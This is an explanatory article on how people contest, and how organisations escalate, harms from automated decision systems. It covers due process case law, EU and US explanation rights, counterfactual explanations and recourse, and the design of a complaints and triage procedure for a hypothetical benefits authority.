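# Escalation and contestation when AI systems cause harm: complaints, human review, suspension and redress

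## Escalation, contestation and the harms they answer

Escalation and contestation are the two main procedures people and organisations use to respond when an AI system causes harm. Contestation is a demand that whoever is responsible for a decision, a system or its use justify, change or undo it. Escalation means passing a case or a warning sign to someone with more authority, under a rule that sets when and how quickly this must happen. A woman who appeals after software refuses her housing benefit is contesting the refusal. A caseworker is escalating if they notice that the same software has refused forty people with similar work histories and refer the matter to a manager who can switch it off. Both hope for redress, meaning whatever puts a harm right: a correction, a new decision, compensation or a change to the system.

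Governments and companies used escalation and contestation long before they began using AI to decide about benefits, credit, insurance and jobs. Software can spread errors further than a careless official, who makes mistakes only in his own files, because a fault in a scoring system recurs in every file with the feature that triggers it until somebody finds the fault.

Contestation has fairly clear limits. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes over AI, counting only those in which identifiable people made explicit demands of identifiable organisations. This excludes ways of evading a system, as well as consultations and feedback forms, which invite views without a direct challenge. Contestation also differs from algorithmic recourse, a machine-learning term for the changes a person could make to their own circumstances to get a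 different output. An applicant who learns that she would qualify with lower savings has recourse, but if the savings on file were never hers, she needs to contest the decision.

Writers on AI use "escalation" for both people's cases and warnings about systems. In *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a 2022 blueprint now available only as an archived document, the White House promised people a "fallback and escalation process" leading to a human when an automated system failed them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) covers how evaluators at the companies that build the most advanced models might get serious or unresolved concerns to someone able to act. Reporting to a single responsible employee is the lighter option. An independent oversight body is a stronger one if it can compel action and someone has defined which concerns are serious enough to send to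 it, though defining them may be difficult.

### Two tracks

A hypothetical benefits authority helps show how the two procedures are connected. It makes 100,000 decisions a year, or 400 per working day, with the help of a scoring system. It refuses 20,000 applicants, 2,000 of whom met the conditions. One refusal in ten is therefore wrong, and the authority wrongly denies benefits to eight people each working day.

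Contestation lets a person dispute a decision in their own case. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), by Lyons and colleagues, sets out the steps. The authority makes a decision, informs the applicant, tells her that she can dispute it and explains it. She then requests a review through some channel, and a reviewer reconsiders the decision. When the fault is in the system itself, the process is escalation, in which someone notices a warning sign and reports it to a person with the power to correct or suspend the software, who then acts.

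Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 wrong refusals happened because the system counts a month's wages twice when an applicant changes employer. If one of the 500 appeals and wins, but the reviewer corrects only that person's file, the system will go on refusing two more such people every working day. If an engineer instead finds and repairs the double counting without telling the appeals staff, the fault no longer affects new applicants, but the people already refused still don't have their money, and most are unaware that a known fault caused their refusal. The authority therefore needs to use appeals to look for faults in the system, and to reopen old cases when it finds one.

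Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, argue that patterns in people's challenges expose blind spots in a model's design, and warn that individual complaints may leave systemic harm unaddressed unless someone aggregates them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes that institutions periodically review recurring complaints and publish how appeals have changed the rules. There is a precedent in EU rules on technology failures at financial firms, which group related incidents that share a root cause (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026). The same paper found no earlier work that had tested escalation criteria against real AI incidents, so it is too early to be confident about where to set the thresholds.

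In practice one track can proceed without the other, sometimes because an organisation prefers it that way. Arkansas used an algorithm to allot hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and nearly half of recipients lost a substantial number of hours. When some of them sued, Pi and colleagues report, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit or a change to the algorithm. Those exceptions helped it to avoid addressing the wider problem. It abandoned the system only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

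### Social, economic and jurisdictional harm

The lost care hours were an economic harm because the algorithm's output took away a service that people must otherwise buy or do without. Social harm affects a person's liberty, reputation or standing with others. In Detroit, a facial-recognition system produced a false match, and police wrongly arrested a Black woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the technology. The two kinds of harm overlap, since someone who is arrested can lose their job.

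"Jurisdictional harm" has no settled definition. Here it means harm that arises or goes unremedied because a system operates beyond the reach of the authority whose rules should govern it. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe and falls outside European jurisdiction. The people whose data it used lost privacy, and the jurisdictional harm is that a ruling in their favour did little to remedy that loss. Pi and colleagues treat jurisdiction as a factor that shapes the outcome of disputes, not as a type of harm. The separate label is still useful because jurisdictional harm needs a different remedy. A better appeals process would not help authorities collect a fine across a border.

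### Who contests, and what

The *affected person* is anyone whose rights, income or opportunities change because of an AI system's output, whether or not they use the system. The *provider* develops the system or puts it on the market; some American laws use the term "developer". The *deployer* uses the system to make or inform decisions or to deal with people. An *authority* is a regulator, tribunal or court that can require the others to act. The invented benefits authority is a deployer despite its name, and the firm that sold it the scoring system is the provider.

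The division matters because each organisation can blame the other. Workday, which provides software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination suit that employers made the hiring decisions and that it merely supplied a tool. The court rejected the argument. Affected people do not always contest alone. In the disputes that Pi and colleagues collected, individuals usually started the challenge when they had suffered a tangible loss, while campaign groups stepped in where the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute to anyone. Their sample comes from incident databases, research and the news, so it over-represents disputes that attracted attention and misses routine appeals that nobody reported.

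An applicant to the benefits authority has four possible targets:

- **The data.** Her file shows wages she never earned.
- **The output.** Her file is accurate and the software ran as designed, but the score is wrong about her. Scores are estimates from other people's cases, and some will be wrong even in a good system.
- **The rule or model.** The system gives weight to something it should ignore. The Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, for instance, treated foreign and dual nationality as risk factors.
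- **The use of the system at all.** She may hold that no score should decide whether a family can pay its rent, however accurate the score is.

Correcting one file can resolve an objection to the data, but a sound objection to the rule applies to everyone the rule has affected, so it belongs on the second track even when it arrives in one person's appeal. Objections to the rule are also far harder to make. *Conceptualising Contestability* analyses submissions to an Australian government consultation. Submitters wanted people to be able to challenge an algorithm's design and training data, but several conceded that individuals would struggle to do so with complex and opaque systems. Houston's teachers faced this difficulty when the company behind the performance scores used to end their contracts withheld its equations and source code as trade secrets, according to the University of Melbourne's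 Pursuit (2021).

People who cannot contest an output sometimes challenge the whole system. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set students' final grades, and critics complained that students had no way to appeal them. Protests followed, and the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments within the year. The switch was easier because those assessments were already available.

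### The roots in due process

Much of the thinking about how to contest an automated decision comes from American constitutional law, particularly the U.S. Supreme Court's welfare case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg*, New York City residents challenged how the city cut off their aid. A caseworker recommended termination, a supervisor agreed, and the recipient got a letter with the reasons and seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement but could not appear before him, testify or question the witnesses against her. If he agreed with the supervisor, the money stopped at once, and only then could she have a full hearing before an independent state officer. The state admitted that it did not keep to its timetable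 for these hearings.

New York already had escalation, since three levels of staff looked at each termination, but it gave recipients no proper chance to contest the decision. The Court required a hearing *before* the aid stopped, with adequate notice of the reasons and an opportunity to answer adverse witnesses and present evidence orally. The decision-maker had to be impartial, have taken no part in the original decision, and state the reasons for the new one. The Court did not require a full trial or a free lawyer. It reasoned that someone with no other income may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that the daily search for food and rent leaves little capacity for fighting a bureaucracy.

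Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court took a more sparing view. It allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, courts now weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
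3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The test looks reasonable for human decisions, but Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) explains why it works badly for software. If a court grants one suspended pupil a full hearing, schools must pay for a similar hearing every time they suspend someone. Having an expert examine a computer system is expensive, but it is paid for once, and after programmers fix the fault, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at a single case therefore counts the whole cost but only a small part of the benefit.

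In an invented example, an expert examination of the benefits authority's software costs $60,000, and each wrongly refused applicant loses $3,000 a year. A court would very likely refuse the examination in one applicant's hearing, because it costs twenty times what is at stake. But if it uncovers the double counting behind 500 refusals a year, it prevents $1.5 million of annual losses, twenty-five times its cost. This is the cost-benefit argument for joining the two tracks. It holds only if the authority repairs the software and not just the applicant's file. It is also somewhat weaker for today's learned models than for the hand-written code Citron had in mind, because a learned model may have no single faulty line to correct, and retraining can bring back an old error.

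Citron argues more broadly that automation blurs a fundamental distinction in administrative law between individual decisions and general rules. Agencies must provide notice and a hearing when they decide about one person, and must usually publish general rules and take comments on them. Programmers who translate policy into code often change it, as they did in Colorado's benefits system, and so make new rules that no one published or could comment on. The software then applies those rules in individual cases, where a hearing officer may presume that the computer is right. As a result, the affected person doesn't get the full protection of either procedure.

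She also noticed that some errors are more likely to come to light than others. Officials will study the algorithm if it lets a terrorist board a plane, but probably not if it flags a four-year-old as a possible terrorist. A benefits authority has the same bias, since overpayments show up in its accounts and wrong refusals mostly do not. The people it refused are its best source of information about wrong refusals.

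### Four ways to write a right to contest

Constitutional due process binds governments, but banks, employers and platforms also make life-changing decisions. American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on system-wide audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should also give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They sort possible designs for this right into four archetypes along two axes.

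The first axis runs from rules to standards. A contestation *rule* spells out the details in advance, such as what notice people get, how long they have to complain and how soon they must have an answer. A contestation *standard* grants a right to contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. On the second axis, a *procedural* design provides a process and stops there. A *substantive* design also supplies the grounds on which a person can win. For the benefits authority, with deadlines made up for the purpose, the four would look like this:

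| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Applicants have 30 days to object and the authority has 20 days to reply. The law sets no grounds for reversal. | The same deadlines apply, and the authority must reverse any refusal that rests on a wrong income figure. |
| **Standard** | Refused applicants "may contest the decision". The authority designs the process. | The law forbids refusals based on inaccurate data and lets applicants contest them. The authority designs the process. |

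Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people contest certain solely automated decisions, is more a standard than a rule. The American Fair Credit Billing Act, which governs disputed credit card charges, is much closer to a substantive rule because it defines a billing error and sets deadlines for both sides.

Standards adapt easily to hiring, lending or content moderation, but they let the party whose decision is being challenged write the procedure. Kaminski told the University of Melbourne's Pursuit that this raises doubts about whether a company can provide adequate process and fair results when its interests diverge from its users'. A detailed rule is easier to enforce, but unless it includes substantive grounds for a challenge, a deployer could meet every deadline and never change a decision. Abiri warns that this sort of empty procedure teaches the public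 that process is a performance.

An individual right to human review is useful even when a system is accurate and well calibrated, because calibration is a property of averages and the 2,000 applicants whom the system gets wrong still need somebody to look at their files. One could object that people gain more from such a system than from a second look by a fallible human. The objection is stronger against an individual right that stands alone, because a person contesting a refusal seldom has the means, or much reason, to challenge a model on behalf of everyone else. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes to fill that gap by giving affected communities group rights to contest AI systems.

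## Telling people about a decision and why it was made

To object to a decision, a person has to know that it was made, that an AI system shaped it, which grounds counted against her, and where and by when to object. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* at least got a letter with reasons and a deadline. A job applicant whose CV is discarded by a screening tool may hear nothing, and cannot tell whether a human read it. Moreira and colleagues list insufficient notice, opaque explanations and unclear appeal routes among the practical barriers to contesting AI decisions.

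Leaving out the grounds for a decision, the appeal deadline or the fact that software was involved causes a different problem in each case. An applicant to the benefits authority who is told the grounds but not the deadline may file her appeal a day late and lose it. If she is told the deadline but not the grounds, she can only write that the refusal seems unfair, and a reviewer looking at the same file and the same score will probably reach the same answer. Someone who doesn't know that software was involved will not think to ask whether it has made the same mistake about other people.

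Deployers can also appear to give grounds without giving any. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, offers an example in a comment on Colorado's draft notice rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026). An employer tells a rejected applicant that it considered her "employment information". That names only a category of data, so she can do nothing with it. If the employer instead told her the real reason, say that her file showed four months of relevant experience and it wanted twelve, she could check whether four months was right, whether the employer applied its own criterion properly, and whether the conclusion it drew from her experience was sound. Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Four months of experience may explain a score of 55, but it doesn't explain why the employer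 interviewed nobody below 60.

### Explanation rights in the European Union

Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data must disclose any solely automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data that people supply themselves, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. These notices usually come before any decision, so they can't contain the grounds for one. After a decision, people can use Article 15 to request the same kind of information about their own case, along with a copy of their data. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), most people discover through such requests that a machine decided about them. Article 22 then lets them contest the decision, but it sets no deadline and names no office to write to.

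In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much an Article 15 answer has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Under the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, such a score can itself count as the decision. When CK asked how the firm had reached its result, it sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had met its obligation, although the firm had sent CK nothing new, so she went back to court.

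The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should give CK. The expert listed the personal data behind her score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to supply the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had described its method truthfully.

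The Court of Justice cared more about whether CK could understand the firm's answer than about how much information it contained. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, because someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. Neither a bare formula nor an account of every computational step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must meet this standard even if its model is complicated. The explanation must show the person which of her data the firm used, and the Court suggested that a national court might accept a description of how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm's actual profile of CK differed from the favourable one it had sent her, it also had to explain the difference.

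Checking whether the data are correct falls under a different part of Article 15, the general right of access. A person who wants to contest a score should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data, because an explanation could be clear and truthful even if the score is based on a false entry that she never sees.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. It held that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case balancing. The balancing adds another stage, however, and by the time of the judgment CK had waited more than five years since the ruling in her favour. Rijo reports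 that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply on 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes, consumers can request a clear explanation, human intervention and a review if automated processing plays any part in their credit assessment.

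Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers cases in which a human made the final decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as a tool for hiring or judging creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is close to Thornhill's distinction between what influenced the output and why the institution acted on it.

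It is less certain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union amended it through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For Annex III systems, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is outside those sections and the Omnibus did not amend it, so as written it has applied since August. But the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, and a deployer could argue that until those rules take effect, there are no high-risk systems to explain.

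It is also unclear whether Article 86 covers older systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this means that a bank might never have to give an explanation under Article 86 if it makes no significant design changes to an old scoring system. The separate duty in Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system has also moved to December 2027. Until then, a person may have a right to an explanation of a system even though the Act does not require anyone to tell her that it is being used.

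### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have to tell applicants more without being asked. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the US laws against discrimination in lending. The Act gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulations, it is not enough to cite internal standards or say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. When the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

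These notices, known as adverse-action notices, are required whether a person or a program made the decision. An American applicant therefore learns of the refusal, and at least of her right to the reasons, even if she doesn't suspect that an algorithm was involved. She may never find out that one was, however, and neither Act requires the lender to reconsider. European law, by contrast, gives people a right to contest the decision but usually no individual reasons until they ask. Even when an American applicant receives a specific reason, she can't always check it. "Delinquent credit obligations" points her to the right part of her file, but she needs the credit report to see which payment the lender means.

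### What would have to change

The Court of Justice suggested that a firm might describe how different data would have changed the result. A common machine learning tool for this is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to a person's data that would have produced a different output, as in "the lender would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Software finds one by searching for an altered version of the person's file that gets the other result but differs as little as possible from the original. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) explain that the method is popular because it takes few resources, works with any model, doesn't require examining the model's internals, and gives an answer a layperson can understand.

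Algorithmic recourse turns such an explanation into advice by looking for the least costly feasible change that flips the output. As an optimisation problem:

minimise *cost*(*x*, *x′*) over every *x′* in *F*(*x*), subject to *score*(*x′*) ≥ *t*

Here *x* is the person's file as recorded, *x′* is a changed version of it, *F*(*x*) is the set of versions she could bring about, and *t* is the pass mark. The feasibility condition rules out advice such as becoming three years younger. The cost is meant to reflect how hard a change would be for her, although many methods only measure how much the file changes.

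A hypothetical lender gives applicants four points for every €10,000 of income and subtracts six for every missed payment. The pass mark is 10. One applicant earns €30,000, and her file shows one missed payment.

| | Income | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File as recorded | €30,000 | 1 | 12 − 6 = 6 | Refused |
| Recourse: earn €10,000 more | €40,000 | 1 | 16 − 6 = 10 | Approved |
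| Contestation: delete the false entry | €30,000 | 0 | 12 − 0 = 12 | Approved |

A recourse program treats the missed payment as fixed, because nobody can undo a past event, so it advises the applicant to raise her income to the €40,000 she needs to reach 10. This advice is accurate about the model. But if the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she already qualified, and would have qualified even on €25,000. If she follows the advice, she may spend years raising her income to make up for another person's debt, and the false entry will still be in her file when she applies to the next lender. The feasibility condition makes recourse practical, but here it also excludes from the advice the one entry she ought to question.

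Discrimination raises a similar problem. People usually cannot change the features that give them grounds for complaint, such as race or age, so Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual will not serve both recourse and contestation. Recourse presupposes that the decision was sound and that both sides want to help, whereas contestation is adversarial. A lender may not want the applicant to find its mistake, and since several counterfactuals are usually true at once, it can pick one that suits it. The philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this practice "explanation hacking". For instance, the lender in the example could truthfully mention only the extra €10,000.

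Huang and Grote propose letting people rely on any counterfactual that shows the decision depended on a forbidden ground, even if another counterfactual involves a smaller change. Their imaginary job applicant, Kenji, would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but the counterfactual about race gives him a reason to demand that the employer revoke its decision. Such counterfactuals can be hard to find, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general, so someone has to test combinations of characteristics. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations to try, and ten give 1,023.

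Even the right counterfactual sometimes needs support from other evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination suit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Showing that he would have got an interview with a better test result establishes that the test mattered, but not that his illness caused the result or that the illness was irrelevant to the work. Behm had job reports to help show that it was irrelevant, but another candidate with the same counterfactual might have none.

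Simple counterfactuals are a flawed guide to recourse because they ignore how one feature affects another. If the lender also counted savings, a higher salary would tend to raise those too, so the applicant would need less than €10,000 in extra salary. Researchers led by Karimi therefore propose modelling these causal effects and using them to find the easiest action. This improves the advice but does not reveal a false entry.

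### Whether explanations expose wrong decisions

Explanation methods do much less to reveal wrong decisions than legal writers often assume. The clearest demonstration is a mathematical analysis in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026). The analysis examines what a loan applicant could prove by comparing an explanation with her intuitions about how a good lender would behave, assuming in her favour that those intuitions are correct.

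Suppose she learns from a counterfactual that the model would have approved someone almost identical to her, with €1 more in income. If a good lender would treat the two alike, the model must be wrong about one of them. But she can't tell which, and perhaps it should have refused both. Another method, LIME, samples the model's outputs around a person's file and fits a simple linear formula to them. If the formula implies that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, the model is probably flawed, but the flaw may be in its estimates for people slightly different from her. The same limit applies to Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient to keep the model's output the same. All three methods can show that the model is wrong about her or someone similar, but not which. Most predictive models make some errors, so a lender can accept this finding and still stand by its refusal.

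How damaging this is depends on what the explanation has to achieve. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies overturning the decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard: it need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. By that standard, a strange counterfactual could still be useful if the reviewer can see the underlying data and not just the explanation. Even so, Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

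*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related result. Explanations from common methods add nothing to what a person could deduce about the decision rule from the decision itself, unless one can assume that the rule is simple or that its outputs are stable. The invented lender's two-part score is simple enough for a counterfactual to be informative. A model with hundreds of interacting features may not be, even though those are the models that people most need explained.

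Legal scholars have criticised technical explanations too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports a questionnaire and follow-up interviews in which they found the explanations hard to understand and short of the information people need to exercise their rights. The researchers could not name one method that complied with the GDPR. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which concentrates on credit scoring, says such explanations result in "regulatory fiction", meaning compliance on paper with little practical effect. None of this work gave explanations to rejected applicants and counted how many wrong refusals they caught. The proofs suggest that applicants who saw only the explanation would catch few at best, but they do not measure how people behave.

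What would help more is evidence about the case itself. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds that they think should oblige a decision-maker to reverse itself by its own standards:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that her file is false and that the true values would have changed the result. A lender that trusts its model has little room to object, because it would have to argue that the model gives the wrong answer when supplied with the right facts.
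- **Disagreement among equally good models.** A lender usually could have trained many models that perform about as well as the one it chose. Say that 70 out of 100 would refuse her and 30 would approve her. If her file warrants approval, 70 of them are wrong, and if it warrants refusal, 30 are. A model drawn at random from the set therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, assuming that her data are accurate.
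- **Facts that the model never considered.** A student whom software flags for cheating may have dated drafts of her essay. The software could have processed everything it had correctly and still be wrong about her.

The first kind is the most practical, and it needs little more than a copy of the data and a way to test corrections. Both this group and Huang and Grote propose letting people submit a limited number of altered files to the model and see the results. In the worked example, one query with the same income and no missed payment would be enough. The drawback is that queries reveal the lender's method. In the example, anyone who saw the raw scores for three well-chosen files could reconstruct the whole formula. A real model would take far more files, and showing only "approved" or "refused" would slow the reconstruction.

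The other proposals cost more, since a lender would have to train and check many extra models or have staff read whatever applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this is a burden, but reply that an organisation that can't give people what they need to contest a decision should perhaps not be automating it.

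## Receiving complaints and sorting them by urgency

Intake is the stage between a person's objection and the start of a review, when the organisation receives the complaint, records it, decides how urgent it is and passes it to someone. Even if an applicant can prove that her file contains someone else's wages, she still needs an office that will accept the proof and read it before she misses her rent.

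A common checklist for complaint procedures is Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. It has eight criteria. Seven apply to any procedure outside the courts, and the last only to procedures that companies run or take part in themselves. They do not bind companies and they predate most of the AI systems now in use, but they translate easily to the invented benefits authority:

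| Criterion | What it would mean at the benefits authority |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | Applicants trust the complaints office, and someone answers for its conduct. |
| Accessible | Applicants know about the office and get help with obstacles such as language or disability. |
| Predictable | The authority publishes the steps, the time each one takes and the possible outcomes. |
| Equitable | The applicant can get the information and advice she needs to argue on fair terms. |
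| Transparent | The office tells her how her case is going and publishes its overall results. |
| Rights-compatible | The remedy meets human rights standards. |
| A source of continuous learning | The office uses complaints to prevent further harm. |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The office consults applicants about the procedure and tries to settle cases by talking to them. |

### Who can complain, where and by when

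People can't complain about an AI system they don't know exists. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public didn't learn about it until October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. If complaints had been due within a year of a decision, some residents would have missed the deadline before they knew about the algorithm. A fairer time limit starts when the person learns that an AI system was involved.

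Even someone who knows about the system may not realise that it has wronged them. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used hiring software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each applicant saw only their own rejection, which looked ordinary, and the pattern became visible only when someone looked at the cases together.

The authority has good reason to accept complaints from people other than the applicant. A relative or adviser can file for the applicant with her permission. A bystander, such as a landlord who notices that several tenants have lost their benefits in the same week, has no right to see their files and cannot ask for new decisions on their behalf. But the authority can treat the landlord's message as a warning about the system and escalate it.

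Organisations do not always welcome such warnings. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, one of the charity's vice-presidents publicly accused the user of lying, then deleted the comments and retracted the accusation. Companies have little incentive to build a good complaints channel unless they fear a regulator, a fine or bad publicity. Apple Card customers alleged that women got worse credit terms than men with similar finances, and one wrote that no appeal had worked. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the customer service and the lack of transparency, so the customers may have had a fair complaint about the procedure even if they were wrong about the cause.

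The affected person may not know which organisation to approach, because one firm may have supplied the data, another the model, and a third may have made the decision. It is simplest for the deployer to accept the complaint and forward to the provider any part that concerns it. The person's deadline for complaining should stop running on the day any of these firms receives the complaint.

Filing a complaint should be free, and people should be able to do it by phone or post as well as online. Even then, it takes time and sometimes expert help, which are hardest to find for the people whom wrong decisions hurt most. Not every kind of complaint needs a special channel. Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group that commented on draft US rules, warned that separate "AI appeals" could bring a system "to its knees" if they covered low-risk tools such as software that digitises documents. The benefits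 authority could avoid this by offering a review of the refusal itself, whichever tools contributed to it.

### Opening a record

The record should contain the decision, the date, the applicant's data, the score, the software version, and what she says is wrong. The version matters because the provider may update the model between the refusal and the complaint, and a reviewer who runs her file again would then be testing a different system.

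Some of this material may disappear unless the intake office acts quickly. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether an AI output is a federal record depends on what the US agency does with it, including whether the agency relies on it in making a decision. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Some outputs that do count may be "intermediary" records, which the agency can destroy once it has created the next record. If a caseworker used an AI summary to write a refusal letter, the agency might keep the letter but not the summary. Other laws may require the agency to keep the summary, but a complaints office should not rely on that. On the day the complaint arrives, it should order everyone who holds material about the case to preserve it.

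### Deciding which complaints go first

Triage means sorting complaints by urgency instead of order of arrival. Urgency depends mainly on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many people it affects. The Guiding Principles use much the same criteria to judge the severity of a human rights impact. Whether a harm can be reversed may depend on how quickly someone acts, because a missed payment that the authority could correct on Monday may have led to an eviction by Friday.

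Giving each complaint the highest urgency level that any single consideration justifies is safer than scoring each consideration and multiplying the scores. Multiplication can rank a minor harm to many people far above a serious harm to one. If a late letter scores 1 for severity and the loss of home care scores 5, a fault that delays 10,000 letters scores 10,000, while a fault that leaves one disabled man without care scores 5.

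The levels below are for the benefits authority, with deadlines invented for the purpose.

| Level | Typical complaint | Deadline | Responsible | Moves up when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction | A wrong address, with no money lost | 10 working days | Caseworker | The error affected a payment, or the deadline passes |
| 2. Review | A refusal that back pay could put right | 20 working days | Reviewer who had no part in the refusal | The applicant may lose food, housing or treatment, or the deadline passes |
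| 3. Urgent review | An eviction date or an interrupted treatment | 1 working day for interim help, 5 for a decision | Senior reviewer who can restore payments | The cause may affect other people, or the deadline passes |
| 4. System review | A suspected fault in many files, or an objection to using the system at all | 1 working day to decide whether to suspend it | Named executive with power to switch it off | The executive misses the deadline, and the case goes to the board |

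A complaint can skip levels. If a level 2 reviewer finds that the software counted a month's wages twice, the reviewer sends the fault straight to level 4, while the applicant's case stays at level 2 and keeps its deadline. Otherwise she might wait months for an engineering investigation when a reviewer could correct her file that afternoon. Some level 4 cases also trigger a legal duty to report an incident, which has its own deadline.

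A missed deadline moves a complaint up automatically, so this doesn't depend on an overworked caseworker admitting to a backlog. The form also has to include a direct question about urgency. Someone who writes "please look at this again" may have no food in the house, and asking whether she can pay for essentials this week would reveal that. A few people will exaggerate, but quickly checking their claims does much less harm than overlooking a real emergency.

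None of this works without enough staff. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture had reached that conclusion. An agency that cannot afford people to oversee its AI will probably struggle to find senior reviewers for a one-day deadline. If it moves them from the ordinary queue, level 2 cases will run late and become urgent too.

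The table is also based on the assumption that most complaints concern an identifiable error, which fits complaints about benefits better than complaints about city planning. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, studied AI systems that rate or generate images of streets in Montréal. Residents agreed more about visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and discussion reduced their disagreements but didn't end them. In one workshop, they compared images from a model tuned on local preferences with those from the original model. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 favoured neither.

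A resident who objects to a city's inclusivity map may therefore have no false entry to correct. Mushkani includes contestation and recourse among the minimum entitlements that cities should provide, and argues that cities should record disagreement instead of treating it as noise. Cities should also have to recommission their AI systems periodically, as they would physical infrastructure. Residents could then challenge the whole system even when no individual has suffered an urgent loss. In the table above, such a challenge goes to an executive who can switch the software off but may be a poor judge of whose idea of a good street should prevail.

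### Whether to suspend the decision during the review

A stay suspends a decision's effects during review. For a family that lives on a benefit, a stay can matter more than the review, because winning after three months does not undo an eviction. This concerned the Supreme Court in *Goldberg*, but it carried less weight in *Mathews*, where the benefits did not depend on financial need.

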